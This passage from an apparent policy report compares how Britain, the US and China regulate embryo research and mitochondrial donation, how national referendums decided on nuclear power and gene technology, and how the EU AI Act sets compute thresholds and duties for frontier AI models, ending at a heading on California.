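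The Act did not allow doctors to put such an embryo in a woman. In 2008 Parliament let ministers permit it through regulations, if both Houses approved them. A long series of reviews followed.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2014 | An HFEA expert panel reviewed the science three times | It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments |
| 2012 | The Nuffield Council on Bioethics examined the ethics | It judged the treatment ethical if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective |
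| 2012 to 2013 | The HFEA ran a public dialogue | It advised ministers that there was general support |
| February 2015 | Parliament voted on the regulations | The Commons approved them by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48 |
| December 2016 | The HFEA considered a fourth scientific review | It agreed to cautious use in selected cases |
| March 2017 | The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic | The clinic could apply on behalf of individual patients |
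| 2018 | An HFEA committee approved the first patients | Treatment could begin |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team published its first results | Eight babies had been born |

Views in the public dialogue differed depending on who took part. Most participants in the workshops and in a survey of about 1,000 people, selected to resemble the wider population, favoured the treatment. Most people who answered a separate questionnaire opposed it. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so it attracted people who already had strong views, and the HFEA was probably right to trust the selected groups more as a guide to public opinion. But opponents could reasonably ask why the HFEA had invited answers that it would then discount.

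Doctors had performed the procedure for 22 women, and seven of them had given birth to eight healthy babies, including a pair of identical twins. In six newborns the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95 per cent lower than in the mother's fertilised egg, and in the other two it was 77 to 88 per cent lower. Symptoms usually appear only when most of a person's mitochondria are faulty, so these levels are unlikely to cause disease, but the children are too few and too young to show that the procedure is safe over a lifetime.

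By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, one at a time. This caution contributed to a delay of more than ten years between the votes and the published results, and some women probably became too old for treatment in the meantime.

### The United States: no public money and no national regulator

American embryo research started from almost the same rule but took a different course. The ethics board that proposed the 14-day limit in 1979 stopped operating in 1980, but federal rules still required its approval before the government could fund IVF research, which created an undeclared moratorium. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996, its annual spending laws have included the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which bars federal funding for creating embryos for research or for research that destroys them.

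When Congress withheld money from embryo research, private funding replaced it, which had not happened with the supersonic airliner. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with support from Geron, a biotechnology company. Some American states ban embryo research, others fund it, and clinics need no federal licence to offer IVF.

By refusing to fund embryo research, the US government also lost influence over it. NIH had steered recombinant DNA research through its grants, but it could not attach safety rules to embryo research without funding it. The 14-day limit never became American law, as the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* points out, though scientists still use it as a guide. In 2016, one American and one British team kept embryos alive for almost two weeks, which gave them a real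 opportunity to exceed the limit. Both stopped by day 14, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, although only the British team would have broken the law by continuing.

Congress is stricter about pregnancies. Since late 2015, another spending clause has stopped the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, including trials of mitochondrial donation. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, carried out a related procedure anyway by transferring the embryo in Mexico. The baby was born in April 2016, before the HFEA had approved its first patient.

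### Edited babies and a declaration without force

The Warnock Committee considered an international approach but thought it premature because countries had different traditions and had not yet formed their own views. National laws could therefore differ, and scientists and patients could travel between countries.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls faced an unknown risk for little benefit. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and they may not have affected every cell.

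Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden this kind of experiment since 2003, but the penalties were weak. According to the Chinese court that tried him, He Jiankui and two colleagues forged ethics documents and sent substitutes to take the fathers' blood tests. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised against them, but none went public. He Jiankui was much less willing to listen than Paul Berg, who reconsidered the SV40 experiment in 1971 because of a single telephone call.

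In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also confirmed the birth of a third edited baby. China then changed its law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal has faced up to seven years in prison. In Britain the same act already carried a maximum sentence of ten years. A British scientist willing to forge documents might have deceived the HFEA for a while, but would also have had to deceive its inspectors and a licensed clinic.

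Years earlier, the United Nations had tried to agree on a common rule for cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the birth of a child who is a genetic copy of somebody else. Almost every government supported that ban. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban the cloning of embryos for research, and Britain, which allowed such research under licence, would not agree. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

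The Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and announced that its policy would not change. In August 2004, the HFEA had licensed a Newcastle team to clone embryos for research. By insisting on the broader ban, its supporters lost the chance of a binding treaty on the one point nearly everyone accepted.

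### Complaints about the regulator

Some of the harshest criticism of the HFEA comes from scientists who have worked under it. In the June 2026 debate Winston, by then a member of the Lords, said that inspectors had praised his laboratory as the best they had seen. He said that a year later, with nothing changed, different inspectors gave it a terrible review, and his colleague Kate Hardy gave up embryo research. Winston called the authority "no longer fit for purpose" and claimed that specialists abroad laugh at it. Deech replied that other countries admired and copied it. Both have a personal stake, and one laboratory's bad experience cannot show how inspections usually go.

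Before Winston, a Commons committee had questioned whether a special regulator was still necessary. In 2005 it called for the HFEA to be disbanded, though five of its 11 members dissented, according to *UK committee split over reproductive technology report*. The committee's report, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005), endorsed Warnock's gradualist approach to the embryo. The UK government planned to merge the HFEA with another regulator while keeping licences and criminal penalties, but dropped the merger after opposition in Parliament.

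The authority itself says its powers are out of date. It can suspend or remove a clinic's licence but cannot impose a fine, so its main penalty may interrupt treatment for the patients the authority is meant to protect. Its remit also depends on physical premises. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members, gives the example of Apricity, an online fertility service that closed suddenly in December 2024. The company arranged treatment at licensed clinics but did not need a licence itself, and the HFEA had no power to help its customers.

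Researchers can now use stem cells to grow embryo models, which resemble early embryos but also fall outside the Act. British researchers have followed a voluntary code for this work since 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to ban the most worrying uses, such as implanting a model in a womb, but opposes treating the models as embryos in law. It notes that a similar legal interpretation in Australia has effectively halted the research there.

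### Moving the line to 28 or 30 days

When Parliament set the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, therefore doubts that the limit was ever much of a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that scientists accepted the limit while it did not restrict their research and began asking for an extension once they could reach it.

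The history supports her, but it also suggests a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Parliament could agree on a limit in 1990 partly because no laboratory, company or patient yet depended on going past it, and the limit was already in force when the technique arrived 26 years later. But the limit now restricts research. Laboratories destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, argues that the limit discourages even projects that would only come close to it.

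In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit on human embryo research from 14 to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). Scientists hope the extra two weeks would help explain miscarriage and developmental disorders. The authority's chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others think scientists should first learn more from the 14 days they already have (*HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*). The campaign group Right To Life UK had already accused the HFEA of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to related proposals to allow embryo banking and loosen safeguards on embryo experiments.

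A more careful test of opinion took place in 2025 and 2026. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with 129 people from 21 community groups and a citizens' summit of around 100 people who broadly reflected the population. The summit met six times and heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and religion. Most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They also opposed research on any embryo that could feel pain. The organisers did not ask them to vote on the options.

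On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had commissioned the dialogue with Sciencewise, recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would give scientists more scope to study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Any project that went beyond 14 days would have its own time limit, written into its licence and enforced by the HFEA. The proposal includes the fixed limit that participants wanted, but the Council chose the number itself. Smajdor also objects that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain from an extension.

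The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her children after IVF, told the Lords in June that the 14-day limit should stay because it marks the point at which an embryo becomes an individual. Her argument is as strong as it was in 1984 because it does not depend on what laboratories can do. Those who favour a 30-day limit must either deny that an embryo becomes an individual at 14 days or argue that research can be acceptable even after it does. Only Parliament can change the limit, and the government said in the same debate that it had no time to reform the Act in the current session.

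## National referendums on nuclear power and gene technology

The participants in Britain's citizens' summit on embryo research studied the question without voting on it, whereas in a referendum the whole electorate votes, usually after much less study. Governments have seldom put a technology to a national vote, and most of those votes have been on nuclear power. Austria held the first binding vote of this kind, according to Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998).

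### A finished power station in Austria

When Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called the referendum in June 1978, the nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 km west of Vienna, was complete and had every permit it needed to start. The strongest argument for a yes vote was "We can't waste all that money", according to *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. A newspaper report at the time, *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, put the station's cost at $425 million.

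Until the mid-1970s hardly anyone in Austrian politics had questioned the project. Kreisky's Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party, the unions and industry all supported it. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how this agreement broke down. Local protests grew into a national movement in 1976, and the government responded with a series of public debates, assuming that people objected because they knew too little. Opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of the national media.

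Kreisky wanted the People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. In the summer of 1978 the party's leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks, saying that it still favoured nuclear power in principle but that the safety questions were unresolved. Kreisky had previously rejected a referendum, but holding one would now let him avoid acting alone. According to *before the referendum* on the plant's website, he expected to win, and opinion polls also pointed to a win.

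In July parliament had passed a law allowing the Zwentendorf plant to start, and on 5 November Austrians voted on whether the law should take effect. According to the same website's *the year 1978*, 1,606,308 people (50.47 per cent) voted no and 1,576,839 voted yes. The plant would have opened if 14,735 of the no voters had voted yes. In December parliament unanimously passed a law against nuclear power in Austria.

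### Whether Austrians were voting on their chancellor

Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost: "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." *1974–1978*, a page by the House of Austrian History, quotes this remark and reports that members of the People's Party then campaigned especially hard against the plant. Many Austrians came to believe in a "Kreisky effect", the idea that voters would have approved the plant if the vote had been only about nuclear power.

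Bayer puts more weight on who didn't vote. Kreisky was using his popularity to get Social Democrats to vote as support weakened in the polls, while the People's Party told its supporters only to follow their consciences. Most of the party's many pro-nuclear supporters therefore had no party line to follow, and turnout was low in places where the party was strong.

Both explanations concern party politics, but the regional results suggest that many people voted on nuclear power itself. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, 84.4 per cent voted no, while in Vienna 55.4 per cent voted yes. People in Vorarlberg had already campaigned against a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, and the largest regional newspaper had opposed nuclear power for years. The national margin was less than one percentage point, so any of these influences could have decided the result.

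Kreisky did not resign, and his party kept him as leader. In May 1979 it won its best result since the war, so if voters had wanted to remove him in November, they had changed their minds by then.

The decision not to open Zwentendorf held even when public opinion turned against it. Support for opening the plant clearly grew between 1978 and 1986, and in 1980 the unions led a fairly successful petition for nuclear power. But both main parties had said that only another referendum could reverse the first, and the Social Democrats tried and failed to arrange one in March 1985. That month the owners, who had kept the plant in storage, agreed to sell it off. By then it had cost 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), including maintenance, according to *after the referendum*. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended any interest in reopening the question.

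### Three options in Sweden and no plain yes

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and Sweden's parliament called an advisory referendum on nuclear power for March 1980. Sweden had six working reactors, two more that were finished but not allowed to run, and four planned or under construction.

The ballot offered three options, called lines. Lines 1 and 2 both promised to bring all 12 reactors into use and then end nuclear power "as fast as possible given the need for electrical power", as the state power company Vattenfall puts it in *The Chernobyl plant*. Line 2 added public ownership of the main plants and measures to save electricity, such as a ban on direct electric heating in new permanent homes. Line 3 would have stopped any more reactors from starting and closed the six working ones within ten years.

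The Moderates, a conservative party, backed Line 1, which got 18.9 per cent of ballots. The Social Democrats and Liberals backed Line 2, which got 39.1 per cent, and the Centre and Communist parties backed Line 3, which got 38.7 per cent. The other 3.3 per cent were blank. Turnout was 75.7 per cent, low for Sweden, according to Folkkampanjen, an anti-nuclear campaign.

These figures allow very different conclusions. The CIA memorandum *Sweden* (1980) combined Lines 1 and 2 and reported a win of 58 per cent to 39 for expanding from six reactors to as many as 12. But every line promised an eventual end to nuclear power, which left no option for voters who wanted to keep it permanently. About 97 per cent of the ballots therefore supported a phase-out at some speed.

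The parties had written the options to suit themselves. Line 2 let the Social Democrats support 12 reactors without campaigning alongside the Moderates. Anti-nuclear critics, quoted in Nuclear Monitor's *25 Years ago* (2005), complained that the other side had used the referendum as "a political tool". But the critics' own option won less than 40% of the vote, and 12 reactors would probably still have beaten a rapid phase-out in a simple two-way vote.

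The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* reported that the referendum was not binding but that party leaders had promised to respect it. Later in 1980, parliament limited Sweden to 12 reactors and set an end date of 2010, which had not been on the ballot. That date gave the last reactors, due in the mid-1980s, about 25 years of operation.

All 12 reactors were running by 1985, but the phase-out was never completed, and six still run. The government forced the two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005. They were about 20 km across the water from Copenhagen, where people had wanted them closed but could not vote in the Swedish referendum. The owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money.

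In February 2009 the Swedish government abandoned the phase-out. Bergenäs argues in *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out* that the country never developed a credible long-term plan for replacing nuclear electricity. In 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. It has since removed the limits on the number and location of reactors, and a law in force since August 2025 offers state loans and price guarantees for new ones.

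Supporters of Line 2 got the extra reactors, which companies could build right away. The phase-out they had also voted for depended on politicians acting decades later, by which time those reactors had made it more expensive. The referendum therefore helped cause the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

### Italy's narrow questions

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: whether to end the government's authority to choose a site when local councils failed to agree, payments to towns that accepted power stations, and the national electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. They could not vote directly to close nuclear power stations because an ordinary Italian referendum can only repeal all or part of a law.

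In Italy, between 72 and 81 per cent voted for repeal. The existing plants could legally have continued operating, but politicians chose to treat the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed them all by 1990. Austria's vote stopped its plant more directly, because the referendum question named it.

Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed a law to bring nuclear power back, and opponents forced a referendum on it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plans and rewrote the law, partly to avoid the vote. Italy's highest appeal court ruled that the vote should go ahead on the new text, and in June 94 per cent voted for repeal.

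That figure exaggerates the agreement, because a repeal referendum in Italy is valid only if more than half the electorate votes. Suppose that out of 100 eligible people, 45 want to repeal a law and ten want to keep it. If all 55 vote, the repeal passes. If the ten stay at home, turnout is only 45 per cent and the law survives. Opponents can thus do better by not voting, as many apparently did in 2011. The tactic failed because turnout reached nearly 55 per cent, and roughly half the electorate voted yes.

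Parliament has now changed course again. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that lets the government write rules for new nuclear plants. The law does not authorise any reactors or name any sites, and the government has 12 months to issue the detailed decrees, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The minister responsible hopes the first plants will open in 2033 or 2034. In a June survey reported in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), about 55 per cent of Italians supported next-generation plants.

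Italian law gives a referendum some protection from parliament. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down an attempt to bring back rules on local services that voters had repealed the year before. But the court accepted that a change in circumstances could justify a new law, which is much easier to argue for nuclear power now that 15 years have passed since the nuclear referendum and Europe has been through an energy crisis. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called in June for another referendum against nuclear power, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026).

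### Taiwan's threshold and the choice of date

Taiwan voted on nuclear power four times between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 about 59 per cent voted to repeal a clause that required all reactors to close by 2025. The repeal took effect, but the reactors had 40-year licences, and two months after the vote the economy minister ruled out extensions and restarts, citing "strong public objection" (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025 when its licence expired.

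The second vote, in December 2021, was about Taiwan's unfinished fourth nuclear plant, which the country had argued over for more than two decades. About 4.26 million people voted against starting it and 3.80 million in favour, according to Focus Taiwan's *REFERENDUMS 2021/4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated* (2021). As in Austria, most voters rejected the plant despite the money already spent on it.

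In August 2025 voters were asked whether Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant should operate again if the regulator found it safe. About 4.34 million voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, but the proposal failed despite winning 74 per cent of the valid votes (Focus Taiwan (2025)). A slightly different version passed in November 2026 with only 62 per cent.

Under Taiwan's law, a referendum passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. Turnout in 2025 was 29.53 per cent, so the proposal needed yes votes on about 85 per cent of the ballots. The threshold has practically no effect once more than half of eligible voters take part. In 2026 turnout was 62.79 per cent, so yes votes on about 40 per cent of the ballots would have met the threshold, and an ordinary majority was enough.

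Timing made much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. The 2025 vote was not held alongside a nationwide election. It came less than a month after a round of votes on whether to recall members of parliament, and some districts voted on seven more recalls the same day. Li, Ho and Chen describe clear voter fatigue in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*. Parliament had also approved the question only 95 days before the vote, without a public petition, which the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform complained about in *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*. A change to the law later in 2025 again allowed referendums to be held alongside national elections, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026), and the 2026 referendum was held alongside local elections.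 Yes votes rose by 3.1 million and no votes by 3.0 million, so more people voted, but the electorate was no more favourable to nuclear power.

The opposition parties that control parliament wrote the 2026 question. It asked whether people supported using nuclear power to revitalise the economy, as a way of abolishing the policy of a "nuclear-free homeland". The question therefore included an economic argument for voting yes, and it named no plant. 品傳媒's *公投 2026最新進展* (2026) reported that opponents called the wording badly designed and its legal effect unclear.

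According to *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過* (陳, 2026), the government must now take steps to carry out the result and may not change policy against it for two years. But the cabinet repeated the conditions it had set before the vote: a safe plant, a solution for the waste and a social consensus. The last is vague enough to delay a restart for a long time. Still, in September, two months before the vote, Taiwan's nuclear regulator had already finished reviewing the state power company's plan to restart Maanshan (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan*, 2026).

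### Voting before anyone builds

Kazakhstan held its vote much earlier in the project, before the government had chosen a builder, so a no vote would have wasted little money. On 6 October 2024, 71 per cent voted to build a nuclear power station, on a turnout of about 64 per cent. But good timing is of limited value when the government controls the debate. President Tokayev, who called the vote, wanted a yes, opponents had little chance to campaign, and police detained several activists beforehand.

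Switzerland votes on nuclear power more often than any other country. In September 1990 the Swiss rejected a complete phase-out, with 47 per cent in favour, but on the same day 54.5 per cent approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants. In November 2016, 54 per cent rejected a Green proposal to close each reactor after 45 years, which would have shut three of the country's five reactors in 2017. Six months later 58 per cent approved an energy law that banned new plants and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe.

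Swiss voters have therefore quite consistently opposed new plants while keeping the old ones. The 2017 vote is weaker evidence than the others because the law also contained subsidies and energy-saving measures, which voters may have cared about more.

The Swiss will vote again on 28 February 2027. Parliament approved a bill to lift the ban on new reactors in June 2026, and a coalition including the Greens and Social Democrats then gathered signatures to force a referendum. The Federal Chancellery accepted 78,922 signatures, and 50,000 were needed, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). Supporters of the bill point out in World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) that lifting the ban would not approve any particular plant. The Swiss procedure is a good way to reverse an old decision,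 because the electorate that made the decision can vote to keep it. Sweden's parliament gave up its nuclear phase-out without holding another referendum.

| Vote | Question | Result | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start the Zwentendorf plant | 50.5% no | Binding | The plant never ran |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Advisory | Six more reactors started; six of the 12 later closed |
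| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped nuclear power | 72% to 81% yes | Binding repeal | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power; build no new plants for ten years | 47% yes; 54.5% yes | Binding | Companies built no new plants |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law on new plants | 94% yes | Binding repeal | No plants built; parliament passed a new law in 2026 |
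| Switzerland, November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years | 54% no | Binding | One reactor closed in 2019 on its owner's decision; four still run |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Approve an energy law that bans new plants | 58% yes | Binding | The ban took effect in 2018; voters reconsider it in 2027 |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 closing date | 59% yes | Binding repeal | Reactors closed anyway as licences expired |
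| Taiwan, December 2021 | Start the fourth plant | 52% no | Binding only if passed | The plant never opened |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 71% yes | Binding | Government chose Russia's Rosatom in 2025 to lead construction |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Operate Maanshan again if safe | 74% yes, below the threshold | Binding only if passed | The plant stayed closed |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Use nuclear power and end the "nuclear-free" policy | 62% yes | Government must act, but existing laws stay in force | No restart yet |

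### Switzerland's votes on gene technology

In June 1998 the Swiss voted on a proposal to ban genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Medical researchers use modified mice to study disease, so the ban would have affected laboratories as well as farms. Scientists demonstrated against the proposal, drug companies paid for a large campaign to defeat it, and the government promised stricter regulation instead. Two-thirds of voters rejected it.

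A narrower proposal succeeded seven years later, in November 2005, when 55.7 per cent of voters backed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified animals on farms. It did not cover laboratory research or imported food. Many farmers supported it because they hoped to sell their produce as free of gene technology. No Swiss farmer was growing modified crops commercially, so the moratorium threatened no existing business.

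The moratorium was meant to give scientists time to study the risks. In 2012 a national research programme reported finding no harm to health or the environment from modified plants. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has now extended it five times in all, most recently until the end of 2030. By then the pause, originally set at five years, will have lasted 25, and the electorate has not voted on it again. The American biologists' pause of 1974 ended after seven months because the people who had called it wanted to resume work. In Switzerland, farmers and shoppers gain little from modified crops, so politicians have had no strong reason to let the moratorium end.

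Unlike the crop moratorium, the nuclear moratorium of 1990 expired. In 2003, 58 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to renew it in a stricter form. The outcomes probably differed mainly because supporters of the nuclear moratorium had to win another vote to keep it, while supporters of the crop moratorium needed only parliament's approval.

### How well voters judge technical questions

Few voters can assess a reactor's safety, but they might still vote as they would if they knew more. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested this in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), using five competing proposals on insurance reform that Californians voted on in November 1988. The proposals were long and technical, and the two sides spent more than $80 million on campaigns that often confused people further.

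Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, recording how they had voted, how much they knew about the proposals, and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. People who knew little about the proposals but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed people. Those who knew neither voted noticeably differently. Knowing who supported a proposal could apparently substitute for knowing its details.

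The sample was small and came from one county. Lupia did not assign knowledge to people at random, so those who had noticed the industry's position may also have differed in other ways from those who had not. Even well-informed people disagree about nuclear power, so voting like them is not the same as being right.

The shortcut also requires an organisation with a clear and stable interest. California's insurers obviously wanted to protect their profits. In Austria, the most visible signal came from the parties, but the People's Party changed its position largely to win an election. Swedes could easily choose between Lines 1 and 2 by following their party, but they might learn little about how the two differed.

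The Swiss results give some further reason for confidence in voters' judgment. Voters rejected a ban that would have hit medical research and accepted one limited to farming, and they distinguished between building reactors and keeping them. This suggests that they noticed what each proposal would do, though it doesn't prove that they understood the science. The failed Austrian debates of 1976 likewise suggest that opposition to a technology can have causes other than ignorance.

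### The case for and against a national vote

The main argument for a referendum is that science cannot settle how much risk is worth taking. Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident, but they cannot determine whether cheaper electricity justifies the risk, and the people who would live with the plant have a strong claim to decide. A vote can also make the losing side accept a decision. Austria's main parties left a finished power station idle for years, even when polls favoured opening it, because they felt bound by a referendum decided by fewer than 30,000 votes.

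The same episode is a strong argument against referendums, because Austria paid for a power station and got no electricity from it. An earlier vote could have stopped the project before most of the money was spent. Politicians also tend to call referendums when it suits them. Kreisky turned to one when parliament would not share the blame, and Taiwan's opposition used one to pressure a government it could not control. A single question also cannot easily deal with replacement power, compensation or waste, the issues on which Sweden's phase-out failed.

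National votes also leave out affected people who live abroad, as at Barsebäck. They control what a country builds much better than what it uses. Italy closed its own reactors but became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear electricity.

This problem is more serious for frontier AI. Voters can reject a data centre, as in the local votes of 2026, but a company can train a model abroad and sell access to it anywhere. A national referendum could still ban certain uses of AI or require a licence to sell it. The question would need to name the activity precisely, because "Should we slow down AI?" would leave politicians as free to interpret the answer as Sweden's parliament was in 1980.

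## Binding law on frontier AI: the European Union, California and New York

Like a referendum question, a law on frontier AI must define precisely what it covers. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to set that scope, and all three leave developers to assess most of the danger themselves. None of them requires a licence for frontier AI, as Britain does for embryo research, so a developer can begin training a model without permission.

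### A threshold measured in arithmetic

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets extra duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of such harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

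A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a fragment of text) that the model processes. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the threshold. But the Act counts all the training a model receives. If the company spends another 2 × 10²⁴ operations on teaching the model to solve problems by trial and error, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. With 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 32 days. The company must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure suggests. The Commission can also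 designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Companies can calculate training compute in advance, which lets regulators act before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as developers learn to do more with the same amount. A small model can also be trained on a large model's answers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it is still well above the European threshold, though below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

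The number is also harder to check than Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute.

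### The duties and the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act states these duties in general terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework setting out in advance which risks they would accept, and to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report on each new model. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach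 and 15 for some other harms. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, the chapter that matters most for frontier AI.

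The duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also have a model taken off the European market, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

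The AI Office has a small staff to use these powers. Soares reported in July that it employed 145 people, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission wanted to add 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The office also faces American pressure. When the Commission fined Google €890 million that summer under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

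### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The rules on frontier models have so far survived better than other parts of the AI Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the Act entered into force in July 2026.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

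The best argument for the delay was that companies could otherwise have faced penalties for failing to meet requirements that officials could not yet explain. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to comply. National governments were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

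Opponents of the delay replied that job applicants rejected by a faulty system will wait another 16 months for protection. By then more employers will have built their hiring around such systems, which is the entrenchment Collingridge warned about. The delay also favoured companies that had done nothing over those that had prepared on time, and it gave both a reason to expect another postponement.

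The case for waiting was much weaker for frontier models, because the code of practice already set out what their developers should do. The EU seems to have accepted this distinction. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### California vetoes one bill and signs another

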